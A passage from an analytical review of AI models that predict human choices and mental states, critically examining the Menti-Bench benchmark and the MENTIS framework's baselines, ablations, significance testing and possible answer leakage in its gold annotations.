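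Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the person actually made. Lower is better, and confident wrong predictions are penalized heavily. Centaur averaged 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and a collection of specialized cognitive models 0.56. These scores correspond to a geometric average probability of about 64 percent for the actual choice with Centaur, 56 percent with Llama, and 57 percent with the specialized models. Centaur did better than the specialized models in all but one experiment.

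Centaur also performed well on tasks that weren't in its training data. Psych-101 includes a game about spaceships looking for treasure. When the same game used magic carpets instead, Centaur scored 0.51, against 0.63 for Llama and 0.61 for a specialized model (lower is better). On logic questions, which the researchers deliberately kept out of the training data, it scored 1.65 against Llama's 1.92.

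One of the tests resembles the task in Menti-Bench, because participants had to predict what another player would do in simple economic games. Taking the participant's role, Centaur predicted human players correctly 64 percent of the time and artificial players 35 percent of the time. The human participants in the original study had also predicted human players more accurately than artificial ones.

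A score near 98.5 would be surprising on data like these, because people facing the same situation often choose differently. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) lists the irreducible randomness of human responses as one possible limit on a model's accuracy.

Most criticism of Centaur concerns what its success means. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behavior without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur performs well but argues that nobody can interpret such a model's performance without closely examining its training data. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* reports that a model with only 0.6 billion parameters can match a reproduction of Centaur on new participants in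 familiar experiments, if the additional training can adjust enough of the model. Size matters more for transfer to unfamiliar tasks. These points weaken the case for treating Centaur's predictions as evidence of a model of the mind, though they don't make the predictions less accurate.

### Stronger successors

*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, October 2026) presents CORE, a model that predicts human choices better than Centaur with about 150,000 times fewer parameters. CORE has six layers of memory. Each layer compares its input with what it has stored and saves only the difference, and the context determines how quickly it forgets. CORE was trained on about 7 million choices from 137 experiments in Psych-201, the successor to Psych-101. The full Psych-201 dataset covers 208,021 participants.

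CORE had a negative log-likelihood of 0.44 per choice on nearly 600,000 choices from sessions that weren't in its training data, compared with 0.65 for Centaur. CORE was ahead in 47 of 62 studies. Centaur's own 0.44 came from a different set of choices. Some of CORE's lead may be due to its training data, which included other participants from all 62 studies, while Centaur probably wasn't trained on some of those studies.

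Binz and Schulz also tested CORE in simulated experiments, where it reproduced 50 of 67 effects from the original studies. It reproduced all 11 effects about exploration but only 7 of 12 about language and social judgment, missing, for example, an effect of wording on moral dilemmas. They suspect that CORE lacks the knowledge people bring from outside the laboratory. Language and social judgment, its weakest area, is close to the area that makes up nearly half of Menti-Bench.

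Chiron, the model that Ye and colleagues presented in November 2026, predicts people's attitudes and traits as well as their choices. It uses part of what is known about a person, such as questionnaire answers or blog posts, to predict answers that the researchers have withheld. For instance, it might use someone's views on family and work to predict how justifiable that person finds cheating on taxes. Across 29 domains, Chiron was right 50.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 39.3 to 41.8 percent for leading general-purpose language models.

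General-purpose models get about four in ten of these answers right, while MENTIS, which runs on such models, gets nearly nine in ten right on Menti-Bench. The results aren't directly comparable, because the number of possible answers varies and predicting a questionnaire answer is different from predicting an action in a scene. But the gap is still a good reason not to read MENTIS's score of 87.9 as the percentage of human behavior it can predict.

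Ye and colleagues describe another weakness that Menti-Bench can't detect. General-purpose models that simulate a group of people tend to make them too similar, which exaggerates experimental effects. Because each scene has one correct answer, Menti-Bench doesn't penalize a model for assuming that everyone would do the same thing. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) goes further toward capturing individual differences by training a model to predict what a person will do in one task from what they did in another.

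### What each kind of test can show

| | Menti-Bench | Psych-101 and Psych-201 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose behavior | fictional characters | real participants |
| Correct answer | the annotators' judgment | what the participant did |
| Situations | everyday scenes | psychology experiments |
| Annotated beliefs and goals | yes, for every scene | generally no |
| Differences between people | hidden by the single answer | visible in the data |

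Recorded choices can show whether a model predicts what real people do and whether its confidence is justified. They show much less about why a prediction failed. If a participant unexpectedly switches to another option, the data don't show whether she had changed her mind about the payoffs or was just bored. A correct prediction can be equally uninformative, since a model can often predict correctly by learning that people tend to repeat what has paid off. Most of these experiments are also very different from situations like a dorm room with a bag on the chair.

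Menti-Bench is more useful for explaining failures because it includes annotations of the intermediate stages. But a mismatch with an annotation shows only that the system's output differs from the annotators' judgment about Amy, not that the system would be wrong about a real roommate.

The right answer doesn't prove in either case that the system reached it the way a person would. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) reports that the details of how people do a task reliably distinguish them from current AI agents, even when both do equally well.

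A fairly cheap study could settle whether the gold letters record what the target will do or what the target should do. Researchers could show the 448 scenes to several hundred people, ask half of them the first question and half the second, and publish the full distribution of answers. Scenes like Dan's would stand out because the two groups would choose different letters. The answers would still be opinions about fictional characters, so predicting real behavior would need a further test with real people, such as one in which someone comes back to find a bag on the chair.

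## Whether spelling out mental states improves prediction

Fei and Zhao compared seven ways of answering the Menti-Bench questions, from guessing without the story to running all of MENTIS. The scores below are averages over eight language models. Every system is scored against the same gold answers, so the scores can be compared even if those answers are poor predictions of real people.

| System | What the model does | Average F1 | Gain |
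|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | guesses from the question and the six options | 31.3 | |
| Direct answer | reads the story and picks a letter | 63.3 | +32.0 |
| Chain of thought | reasons in writing, then answers | 74.6 | +11.3 |
| Self-consistency | does this six times and takes the majority answer | 77.9 | +3.3 |
| Free-text state | writes notes on the state of the scene, then answers | 80.3 | +2.4 |
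| Structured state | fills in the physical and mental fields, then answers | 82.6 | +2.3 |
| MENTIS | also derives the target's observation, then simulates and grades a future for each option | 87.9 | +5.3 |

MENTIS beats direct answering by 24.6 points, but chain of thought and voting account for 14.6 of those, and neither requires a world model. Self-consistency, which combines the two, is therefore a fairer baseline. MENTIS beats it by 10.0 points, or about 45 of the 448 scenes.

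The direct-answer score is also oddly low. According to the paper, all reported runs used medium reasoning effort. A model that can reason silently before it replies should therefore already do some reasoning for a "direct" answer, and asking for written reasoning should add little. Yet it added 9.6 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly as much as the 11.1 points with GPT-4.1, which can't reason silently. Perhaps the direct-answer prompt suppressed the silent reasoning, but the paper doesn't cover this.

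### Results for each model

Five of the models come from OpenAI and three from Anthropic.

| Model | Direct answer | Self-consistency | Structured state | MENTIS | MENTIS without mental half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.6 | 83.6 | 87.5 | 90.7 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.4 | 79.5 | 83.8 | 90.1 | 78.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5 | 76.9 | 83.0 | 87.1 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 59.8 | 74.4 | 79.6 | 85.3 | 72.3 |
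| GPT-4.1 | 56.9 | 73.2 | 77.0 | 84.9 | 68.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 68.0 | 80.7 | 84.9 | 90.1 | 79.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.9 | 79.4 | 85.1 | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.3 | 75.5 | 79.9 | 86.1 | 75.0 |

The seven systems rank in the same order for all eight models, though some of the gaps between them are tiny. With GPT-5.6 Sol, free-text notes beat self-consistency by 0.4 points, or about two scenes. Fei and Zhao describe a suitable significance test, the exact McNemar test, which counts only the scenes that one system gets right and the other gets wrong, but they don't report its results. If, for example, only free-text notes had been right on 20 scenes and only self-consistency on 18, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 87 percent of the time.

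The last step, from the structured state to MENTIS, adds 3.2 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 14 scenes. Whether that gain is significant depends on the missing counts of wins and losses. With 24 wins and 10 losses, the p-value would be about 0.02, and with 34 and 20 it would be about 0.08. The difference is in the same direction for all eight models, which strengthens the evidence, but they answered the same scenes, so the results amount to fewer than eight independent confirmations.

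The evidence for the lead over self-consistency is much stronger. This lead is smallest with GPT-5.6 Sol, at 7.1 points. Even there, if we treat F1 as accuracy, the least favorable counts that fit the two scores give a p-value of about 0.005.

With MENTIS, all eight models make between 43 and 52 percent fewer errors than with self-consistency. The paper concludes that explicit structure helps weaker models most, which is true if the gain is measured in points. MENTIS adds 11.7 points to GPT-4.1's self-consistency score and 7.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol's. But GPT-4.1 had more errors to correct, and the percentage reductions are nearly the same, at 44 percent for GPT-4.1 and 43 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A similar reduction across models is arguably a better result for MENTIS than the one the paper emphasizes, since a benefit that went mainly to weak models would be likely to disappear as models improve.

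### Removing half of the state

Fei and Zhao also ran ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system to see what it contributed.

| Version of MENTIS | Average F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 87.9 | |
| Physical and mental transitions predicted independently | 81.5 | −6.4 |
| Without the mental half of the state and observation | 75.8 | −12.1 |
| Without the physical half of the state and observation | 71.4 | −16.5 |

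This order is also the same for every model. Although MENTIS is designed to model minds, it loses more without the physical half, probably in part because the framework counts speech, gaze and facial expressions as physical. Without that half, MENTIS loses everything that anyone in the scene is saying.

Without the mental half, MENTIS still has Lisa's remark that she thought Amy was done painting, from which an evaluator could infer a good deal. It would probably lose Lisa's rule about her gear, which she stated days earlier. The ablated system still has much more information about people than the object-only program in the mug example. It scores 75.8, which is 12.5 points above direct answering, so MENTIS keeps about half of its advantage without any explicit mental state.

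The version with independent transitions scores 81.5, below the 82.6 of the structured state, which simulates nothing. It does worse than the structured state with six of the models, the same with Claude Haiku 4.5 and slightly better with GPT-5.5. Simulating the physical and mental futures separately therefore seems no better than not simulating them at all. This is good evidence for the joint state, because simulation seems to help only when each prediction can use both the physical and mental halves of the present scene.

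### Scene types and media

Under the framework, MENTIS should help most where a decision depends on what people think and feel. The paper tests this only with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Scene type | Scenes | Direct answer | Self-consistency | MENTIS | Gain over direct answer | Gain over self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 213 | 66.5 | 85.2 | 92.9 | +26.4 | +7.7 |
| Risk or norm | 51 | 70.0 | 82.3 | 89.7 | +19.7 | +7.4 |
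| Spatial or perceptual | 58 | 71.0 | 82.0 | 89.5 | +18.5 | +7.5 |
| Object or resource | 126 | 74.0 | 82.2 | 88.0 | +14.0 | +5.8 |

Fei and Zhao say their results confirm that mental modeling is necessary, because MENTIS improves on direct answering by 26.4 points on interpersonal scenes and 14.0 on object scenes. Self-consistency already produces most of this difference between scene types, gaining 18.7 points on interpersonal scenes and 8.2 on object scenes. MENTIS's additional gain over self-consistency is nearly the same for three of the four types. It is 0.2 points larger on interpersonal scenes than on spatial ones, where a single scene counts for 1.7 points.

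Interpersonal scenes benefit most from reasoning of almost any kind, and the table gives only weak evidence that they benefit especially from MENTIS. MENTIS's published gain over direct answering is 1.9 times as large on interpersonal scenes as on object-centered ones, and its gain over self-consistency is 1.3 times as large. Both ratios are well below the claim in the paper's appendix that the machinery's value is "three times larger" on interpersonal scenes.

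The gain over direct answering varies little with where a scene takes place, ranging from 19.1 points in institutions such as schools to 22.8 in shops and other commercial settings. This fits the paper's prediction that the gain depends on the kind of reasoning rather than the setting.

Direct answering scores higher on text (70.8) than on pictures (67.0) or video (64.8). MENTIS scores 90.5, 91.2 and 90.9, which are gains of 19.7, 24.2 and 26.1 points. With the structured state, the scores are already nearly equal, at 87.6, 87.2 and 87.3, which suggests that writing the scene down is what helps with pictures and video.

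There are only 28 videos, though, so the six percentage points that direct answering loses between text and video amount to fewer than two scenes. If MENTIS answered 25 videos correctly, the 95 percent confidence interval, using the Wilson method the paper recommends, would run from 73 to 96 percent.

Fei and Zhao tested whether the systems use the images and sound by removing some of them. Replacing pictures with neutral captions lowered direct answering's score by 2.8 points and MENTIS's by 6.4. Removing the sound from the videos lowered the scores by 2.7 and 6.1. With the sound alone, MENTIS's score fell by 18.8 points to 72.1. Fei and Zhao take MENTIS's larger losses as a sign that it uses more of the evidence. The losses could also mean that MENTIS is more fragile, because its later stages work only from the parsed state and can't recover a detail that the parser never received.

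### Is an explicit mental state necessary?

The paper treats the rising scores as proof that explicit mental world modeling is necessary. Without its mental half, MENTIS loses 12.1 points and averages 75.8. This drop seems to be the most direct evidence for the claim, but it leaves MENTIS below self-consistency, which involves no separate written state, averages 77.9, and scores higher with all eight models.

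Self-consistency is given the whole story and can infer from it what Lisa thinks. The evaluator in MENTIS receives only the output of the earlier stages, so deleting the mental half of that output removes information it can't get any other way. The ablation therefore shows that MENTIS needs information about minds, but not that other methods need to store that information in the same way.

Chain of thought and self-consistency probably also spell out mental states. A model that reasons in writing about Amy's room is likely to write that Lisa thinks the painting is finished. The paper doesn't report how often this happens. If it happens in most of the chains, comparing self-consistency with MENTIS means comparing two ways of spelling out mental states. Some of the 11.3 points gained from chain of thought would then be evidence that spelling out mental states helps, and the case for MENTIS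 in particular would rest on the last 10 points.

It is hard to tell how much of those last 10 points comes from spelling out mental states, because the free-text notes can describe minds as well as objects and the structured form adds fields for both. Nobody ran the structured state without its mental fields, which would have been the simplest test of what those fields contribute when the model can still read the story.

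The final step adds the target observation, the simulated futures and the comparative grading together, so their individual shares of the 5.3 points are unknown. Grading could matter a lot by itself, because a model that has to rate all six options for social appropriateness and rank them might give a rude option a low score without simulating anything. Running the evaluator on the present state alone would show how much of the gain is due to grading.

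### Does extra computation explain the gain?

Fei and Zhao say that extra computation doesn't explain MENTIS's lead, because self-consistency samples six chains of reasoning and still trails by 10 points. But their description of MENTIS implies about 16 to 21 model calls per scene, which is more than self-consistency used. They mention "cost columns" with token totals, but none of the paper's tables has one. A fair test would give self-consistency the same number of tokens as MENTIS.

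More samples would probably not have closed the gap. Going from one chain to six added only 3.3 points, and voting can't fix a mistake that a model makes more often than it gives the right answer. If a model picks the right option in 40 percent of its chains and the same wrong option in 50 percent, extra samples make the wrong option more likely to win the vote.

The intermediate systems are better evidence against the compute explanation than MENTIS is. Free-text notes and the structured state both beat six chains of reasoning, and they probably need only one or two calls per scene because neither simulates futures.

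Much of the gap between the structured state and MENTIS might come from extra attempts rather than from simulation. A majority vote over six structured-state answers would help test this, but that baseline is missing. If voting added the same 3.3 points there as it did to chain of thought, the result would be 85.9, which is 2.0 points below MENTIS. This is a rough guess, since voting might help less when the answers are already better.

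### Can a weaker model with MENTIS beat a stronger one?

GPT-4.1 with MENTIS scores 84.9, compared with 83.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol with self-consistency. Gen-ai.news presented this as a finding that smaller models using the framework can outperform larger ones that ignore human psychology.

GPT-4.1 with full MENTIS does beat GPT-5.6 Sol with self-consistency, but only by 1.3 points, or about six scenes. GPT-5.6 Sol was also taking psychology into account, since it read the whole story and reasoned about it six times. With a structured state and no simulation, it scores 87.5, well ahead of GPT-4.1 with full MENTIS. The result is therefore stronger evidence that self-consistency is a weak method than that older models can catch up. It might still matter to someone who has only the weaker model, provided that 16 or more calls to it cost less than a few calls to the stronger one.

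GPT-4.1's score may also have benefited from a stronger model, since the paper doesn't name the model that split the options into actions and meanings. The effect is probably small, because skipping this stage raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 0.7 points. A larger uncertainty is whether the world model, the target agent or the judge runs the evaluator that grades the branches, which the paper doesn't specify. The paper keeps the target agent and the judge fixed, so if either did the grading, GPT-4.1 would not have been choosing its own answers.

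The contradiction over whether the results include the 30 calibration scenes matters less. If they do, and MENTIS got all 30 right, its average on the other 418 scenes would be 87.0 instead of 87.9. That 0.9-point drop couldn't explain a 10-point lead, though it is larger than some of the smallest differences in the comparison.

### Do models use the mental states they infer?

MENTIS assumes that a model will predict what a person does better if it first writes down what the person thinks. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) provides independent evidence for this. It contains 1,147 two-sentence stories, written with the help of language models, that three human reviewers approved in every respect. In one story, Mary takes a can of Pringles to a supermarket cashier, and the chips inside are moldy. A model taking the test has to say whether Mary is likely to know about the mold,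 whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gets 50 percent right on average.

GPT-4o answered 95.6 percent of the questions about knowledge correctly, but only 49.5 percent of those about behavior and 15.3 percent about reasonableness. The reasonableness score is so far below chance that the model must keep making the same mistake. It seems to answer as if Mary had also read that the chips were moldy, which is the mistake the object-only program makes about the mug. A later version of the paper adds GPT-5, which scored 98.5, 64.4 and 40.0 percent. The best model on behavior was o1-preview, with 84.1 percent.

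Gu and colleagues then tried three kinds of help. They told the model in general terms to consider everyone's mental state, asked it to think step by step, or put its own answer about what Mary knows into the prompt. The table shows the percentage of behavior questions that each model got right.

| Model | No help | General instruction | Step by step | Reminder of its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
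| GPT-4o | 49.5 | 47.3 | 62.8 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58.2 | 64.5 | 57.2 | 89.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0 | 68.9 | 77.2 | 96.9 |

The reminder raised each model's score by about 30 points, far more than step-by-step reasoning did. Another story shows why reasoning alone can fail. Emily's neighbor sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. Reasoning step by step, GPT-4o concluded that the neighbor would stay away and call animal control because the snake was dangerous, without considering whether the neighbor knew it was there.

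This result supports spelling out mental states more directly than the MENTIS results do, because the model and the question stay the same and only the model's earlier answer is added. It also suggests a method that needs much less compute than MENTIS. A researcher could ask a model what Amy and Lisa each believe, put the answers before the Menti-Bench question and let the model choose. If the score came close to 87.9, prediction would need the written beliefs but not the simulated futures.

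But Amy's scene is harder than Mary's. In Mary's story only one fact is hidden, and the reminder signals that it matters. In Amy's room, the model would have to find the important belief or rule among many. Knowing what somebody believes also isn't always enough to get the answer right. Even with the reminder, GPT-4o judged only 42.2 percent of the actions correctly, and Llama 3.1 405B 25.8 percent.

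*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* repeats the reminder test on smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified what the characters knew 99.4 percent of the time but predicted only 28.9 percent of their actions. The reminder raised the accuracy of its action predictions to 63.2 percent, and brief extra training on a related question raised it to 69.7 percent. The size of the gap depends on the method, since Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1 and 38.5 percent for the same model on the same set of stories.

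The paper also compares written states with a method in which the model sees a few solved questions first. On Hi-ToM, a test of nested beliefs, solved questions raised Llama's score from 41.4 to 60.3 percent, while the best prompting method, which tracks beliefs explicitly, reached 47.5. On OpenToM, which uses stories with several characters, solved questions raised the score from 42.5 to 56.4 percent, while the best prompting method reached 48.8. The solved questions came from the same groups of stories as the test questions, which makes them unusually helpful. Even so, they sometimes lowered scores. On the Mary-type stories, Llama's score for judging reasonableness fell from 26.2 to 14.0 percent. Still, for these small models, solved questions often helped more than writing down beliefs. Fei and Zhao didn't compare MENTIS with solved questions.

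Larger models can also fail to act on beliefs they can identify. *ToMAS* (2026), which turns failures of teams of AI agents into a test, cites other researchers' finding that leading models could report a partner's beliefs but still scored zero on the hardest tasks that required acting on them in a simulated household.

*CoSToM* (Deng, 2026) improved a language model's social reasoning and dialogue without writing out mental states. It first located the layers that carry information about mental states, then adjusted the activity in those layers. Like the experiments in which researchers read characters' beliefs out of a model's internal activity, this result suggests that the difficulty often lies in getting a model to use what it already represents. Writing the belief down is one way to do that, and it also works on models whose internals outsiders can't access.

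A model that answers correctly may also fail when the story changes slightly. In 2023, the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman reported that language models failed on trivially altered versions of theory-of-mind tasks. In the mug scene, for example, the cabinet might have a glass door, so that the woman can see the mug and has no reason to go to the table. The models Ullman tested are now old, but the method is still good. Fei and Zhao similarly recommend that future tests use pairs of scenes that differ in a single mental variable, but they report no such pairs for Menti-Bench. A model could therefore score well on Menti-Bench even if its answers wouldn't change when they should.

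### Do reasoning models still need the help?

Models trained to reason at length before answering might not need a written mental state, but the evidence so far is mixed. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same families on three theory-of-mind tests. The reasoning models did better on ToMBench, which covers many kinds of mental states. On ToMATO, which uses conversations, the non-reasoning model scored higher in every comparison. For example, DeepSeek-V3 scored 78.2 percent, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.9 percent. On Hi-ToM, neither type did consistently better.

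More reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. On Hi-ToM, OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8 percent at its lowest effort setting to 69.3 percent at its highest. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes clustered in responses of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation itself leads to failure on difficult questions.

The limit on output length may explain part of this. Where possible, the researchers capped output at 2,048 tokens, roughly 8,000 characters of English, so some of the long, wrong responses may have run out of space before reaching an answer. In a further experiment, they stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, and its score rose from 48.1 to 70.6 percent. The score would rise like this if the model had often failed to finish, but also if longer reasoning had been leading it from correct answers to wrong ones.

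*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) takes a more favorable view, arguing that reasoning makes models more robust on these tasks. The SimpleToM results don't clearly support either view. DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview predicted behavior better than any non-reasoning model, but o1 got only 58.8 percent right, below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 67.0 percent. Raising o1's reasoning effort to the highest setting added 1.4 points.

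Another finding by Gong and colleagues suggests that MENTIS might help for a reason that has little to do with mental states. When they removed the answer options from Hi-ToM, DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B did much better. With the options present, these models had been looking for the best fit instead of working out the answer from the story. According to Fei and Zhao, the first two stages of MENTIS use the scene but not the six options, so the model has to settle on an account of what is going on before it compares the choices. Having a model describe the scene in an ordinary chain of thought before it sees the options would show how much of the benefit comes from that order alone.

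## Whether simulating transitions is the main limitation

With MENTIS, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 90.7 on Menti-Bench, 7.8 points below the human score of 98.5. Fei and Zhao attribute most of that gap to mistakes in the intermediate stages, above all in the stage that simulates what each action would lead to. They base this on oracle substitution, in which they replace one stage's output with its gold annotation, let the model do the rest, and measure how much the score rises.

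For Amy's scene, the gold state is the annotators' description of the dorm room, including Lisa's rule about her gear. The gold transitions are their descriptions of what would follow each of the six actions. A gold action is just the text of the option, which MENTIS uses without splitting it into a carrier and a meaning.

Robotics researchers use the same method. In *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026), one robot controller's success rate rose from 83.33 to 92.33 percent when the controller received an object's true velocity instead of an estimate. The paper calls such results "diagnostic upper bounds", because no working system would have perfect information. The gains in the table below are upper bounds in the same sense.

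| Stages with gold annotations | F1 | Gain | Share of the gap to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7 | | |
| Action | 91.4 | +0.7 | 9% |
| Observation | 92.4 | +1.7 | 22% |
| State | 93.5 | +2.8 | 36% |
| Transition | 94.2 | +3.5 | 45% |
| State and observation | 94.6 | +3.9 | 50% |
| Observation and transition | 95.3 | +4.6 | 59% |
| State and transition | 95.8 | +5.1 | 65% |
| State, observation and transition | 96.5 | +5.8 | 74% |
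| All four | 97.0 | +6.3 | 81% |

Gold transitions close 45 percent of the gap (3.5 of 7.8 points), and all four substitutions together close 81 percent. Fei and Zhao attribute the remaining 1.5 points to the grading of the branches, the decision rule or the difficulty of the scenes.

Mental World Modeling runs these tests only on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the paper. A weaker model might misread more scenes, which would make state parsing matter more, but the paper doesn't test this.

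### How one mistake counts twice

The four separate gains add up to 8.7 points, which would explain 112 percent of the gap, but making all four substitutions together gains only 6.3 points.

Lisa's rule shows how this happens. If the parser leaves the rule out, MENTIS simulates a harmless future for option D, in which Amy moves the bag herself, and may choose that option. The gold state fixes this because the simulation then starts from a state that includes the rule. The gold transitions also fix it, even if the parsed state lacks the rule, because the annotators' future for D includes the broken rule and the damage to the friendship. The scene therefore adds to both the 2.8 points for states and the 3.5 points for transitions, but it counts only once when both are gold.

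This affects how parsing and transitions rank. Gold states and gold transitions together gain 5.1 points, which is 1.2 less than the sum of their separate gains. This overlap, about five records, seems to come from scenes that either substitution would fix. Some of these may be borderline cases that any extra help would have corrected. But where the parser made the original mistake, as in the example, the error should count as a parsing error, because a bad simulation can't corrupt a state that MENTIS has already recorded. If all of the overlap is assigned to parsing, then parsing accounts for 2.8 points and transitions for 2.3, which reverses the published order. Once both the state and the observation are gold, gold transitions add only 1.9 points.

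Which count to use depends on the question. If only one stage could be perfected, transitions would be the best choice, since they give the largest separate gain, 3.5 points. For finding where the mistakes begin, there is at least as much reason to look at parsing. Neither count fully supports Fei and Zhao's claim that the limit is "simulating how the coupled world changes, not representing what it currently is". A gold description of the current scene adds 2.8 points, so representing it is clearly part of the problem.

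They also point out that every combination with gold transitions beats those without, but they tested only one combination without gold transitions, which was state and observation.

### A lead of three records

Even on the published count, transitions lead parsing by only 0.7 points, or about three of the 448 records. The exact McNemar test can show whether a lead this small is statistically significant.

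Let *b* be the number of records that only the version with gold transitions gets right, and *c* the number that only the version with gold states gets right. If the two versions were equally good, each of these records would be like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that fair tosses would come out at least as lopsided as the actual result:

*p* = 2 · Σ C(*b* + *c*, *j*) · (½)ᵇ⁺ᶜ, summing over *j* from 0 to the smaller of *b* and *c*

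Here C(*b* + *c*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* records from *b* + *c*, and a result above 1 counts as 1.

A lead of three records means that *b* − *c* = 3. The p-value is lowest when *b* = 3 and *c* = 0, which is like three coin tosses all landing the same way, and gives *p* = 2 × (½)³ = 0.25. Adding the same number of records to both sides makes a lead of three less surprising. For example, *b* = 4 and *c* = 1 gives 0.375, and *b* = 5 and *c* = 2 gives 0.45. So the p-value can't be below 0.25, whatever the individual answers were.

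The *p*-value is probably much higher. Adding gold transitions to gold states gains 2.3 points, or about ten records, and adding gold states to gold transitions gains 1.6 points, or about seven. If the combined system solves every scene that either substitution solves alone, the split is roughly ten against seven, and *p* is 0.63. For *p* to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, one stage would have to lead by at least six records, or 1.3 points, even if the other side had none.

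Chance variation between runs is a further problem. Fei and Zhao note that randomness in the language model's answers can change the results from run to run, but they don't report how much the score varies. Suppose 20 of the 448 scenes are toss-ups, which the model gets right half the time. Two runs of the same system would then differ by three or more correct answers 43 percent of the time.

The evidence that both stages matter is stronger. Gold transitions gain about 16 records over ordinary MENTIS, and gold states gain about 13. Even if each substitution also spoiled five scenes that MENTIS had got right, the p-values would be about 0.002 and 0.01. Transitions and parsing are therefore the best candidates for the two largest sources of error, though the results don't show which is larger. Parsing also leads observation by only about five records (*p* is at least 0.06). The gain of about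 three records from gold actions could easily be noise.

### Do the gold futures give away the answer?

In the robotics test, the true velocity came from a simulator, which computed it the same way whether or not the robot succeeded. People wrote the gold futures in Menti-Bench, and they presumably knew which option was correct. In Amy's scene, the future for the correct option describes relief and a return to work, while the future for option D describes a broken rule and a damaged relationship. A reader who had never seen the story could guess which option the annotators preferred.

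If that is common, the 3.5 points reflect both the benefit of an accurate forecast and the benefit of a hint. A gold state can also contain a hint, for example by mentioning the one rule that decides the case and leaving out a dozen that don't. But all six options share the same state, while each option has its own future, which can point directly to the answer. Hints would therefore probably inflate the gain from transitions more than the gain from states.

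*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured this kind of leak in written explanations. A language model was given only the explanation a person had written for an answer. It could work out the answer about 85 percent of the time on a set of commonsense questions and about 97 percent on a set about how two sentences relate. Hase and colleagues don't consider such explanations bad, since a good reason often reveals its conclusion. They measure how much explanations help in the cases that leak and in the cases that don't, then average the two results.

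The same method would work on Menti-Bench. A researcher could show a model the six gold futures without the story or the options and ask which one belongs to the correct action. GPT-5.6 Sol already scores 33.2 from the options alone, so a score near 35 would be reassuring, but a score near 90 would suggest that the gold futures reveal the answer by themselves. The researcher could then recompute the gain from gold transitions using only the scenes in which the model guessed wrong.

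Another check would be to rewrite the futures in neutral language, so that "Amy is relieved" might become "Amy sits down and picks up her brush". *RORA* (2024) presents a related method for explanations, which finds the words that give away the answer and trains an evaluator not to rely on them. But neutral wording can also remove real consequences. Option D breaks Lisa's rule, for example, and any good simulation should include that.

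The most convincing check, and the most expensive, would be to show new annotators the story and a single option each, without telling them whether it was correct, and have them write down what would happen next. If their predictions also raised the score by about 3.5 points, the gain would come from better forecasts.

The existing results suggest that any leak of the answer is only partial. MENTIS still gets about 26 scenes wrong with gold transitions, which would be surprising if the answer could be read directly from the futures.

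### Why changes in people's minds are hard to predict

This is difficult partly because nobody can record the correct answer. A camera in the dorm room would show whether Lisa picked up the bag, but not whether the request annoyed her, and even Lisa may not be sure. An annotator has to infer her next state of mind from a story that ends before the action.

Language models have also had trouble following changes in what people think. *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the DynToM test, on which ten language models trailed humans by 44.7 percent on average. The models did much worse on questions about how a mental state had shifted. As mentioned earlier, newer models have done much better on DynToM. *Beyond Large Language Models* also describes a system that continuously updates its record of a person's mental state.

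Memory problems may partly explain the remaining weakness. In *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026), six language models reliably identified what somebody currently believed but struggled to recover what that person had believed before changing their mind. The conversations were synthetic and contained wording that may have alerted the models to belief changes. A written state should help, since the old belief remains recorded.

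Both tests are easier than simulation in one respect, because they cover changes that have already happened in the text, whereas MENTIS has to predict how Lisa will react to a request that Amy hasn't made yet.

### Physical world models also get consequences wrong

Transitions are a weak point even where a camera can record what actually happens. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the comparison with real robot runs described earlier, tested seven physical world models on picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. About 40 percent of the attempts recorded with human operators failed, so a model that assumes success will often be wrong.

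All seven models reproduced the arm or hand better than the object it was handling. IRASim, for example, scored 78.8 out of 100 for the position of the robot arm and 29.1 for the object. In one generated video, the arm stayed close to the real one, but a drawer that the real robot had closed was still open.

Errors also accumulated, and every model's overall score (an average of its scores for outcomes, positions and appearance) fell over longer recordings. The score of the strongest model, GE-Sim 2.0, fell the least, from 73.86 over the first 30 seconds to 63.33 over complete recordings of about two minutes, but its pretraining had used a robot closely related to the test robot. On a different robot, its lead over the next-best model in the first 30 seconds shrank from about 20 points to about 7.

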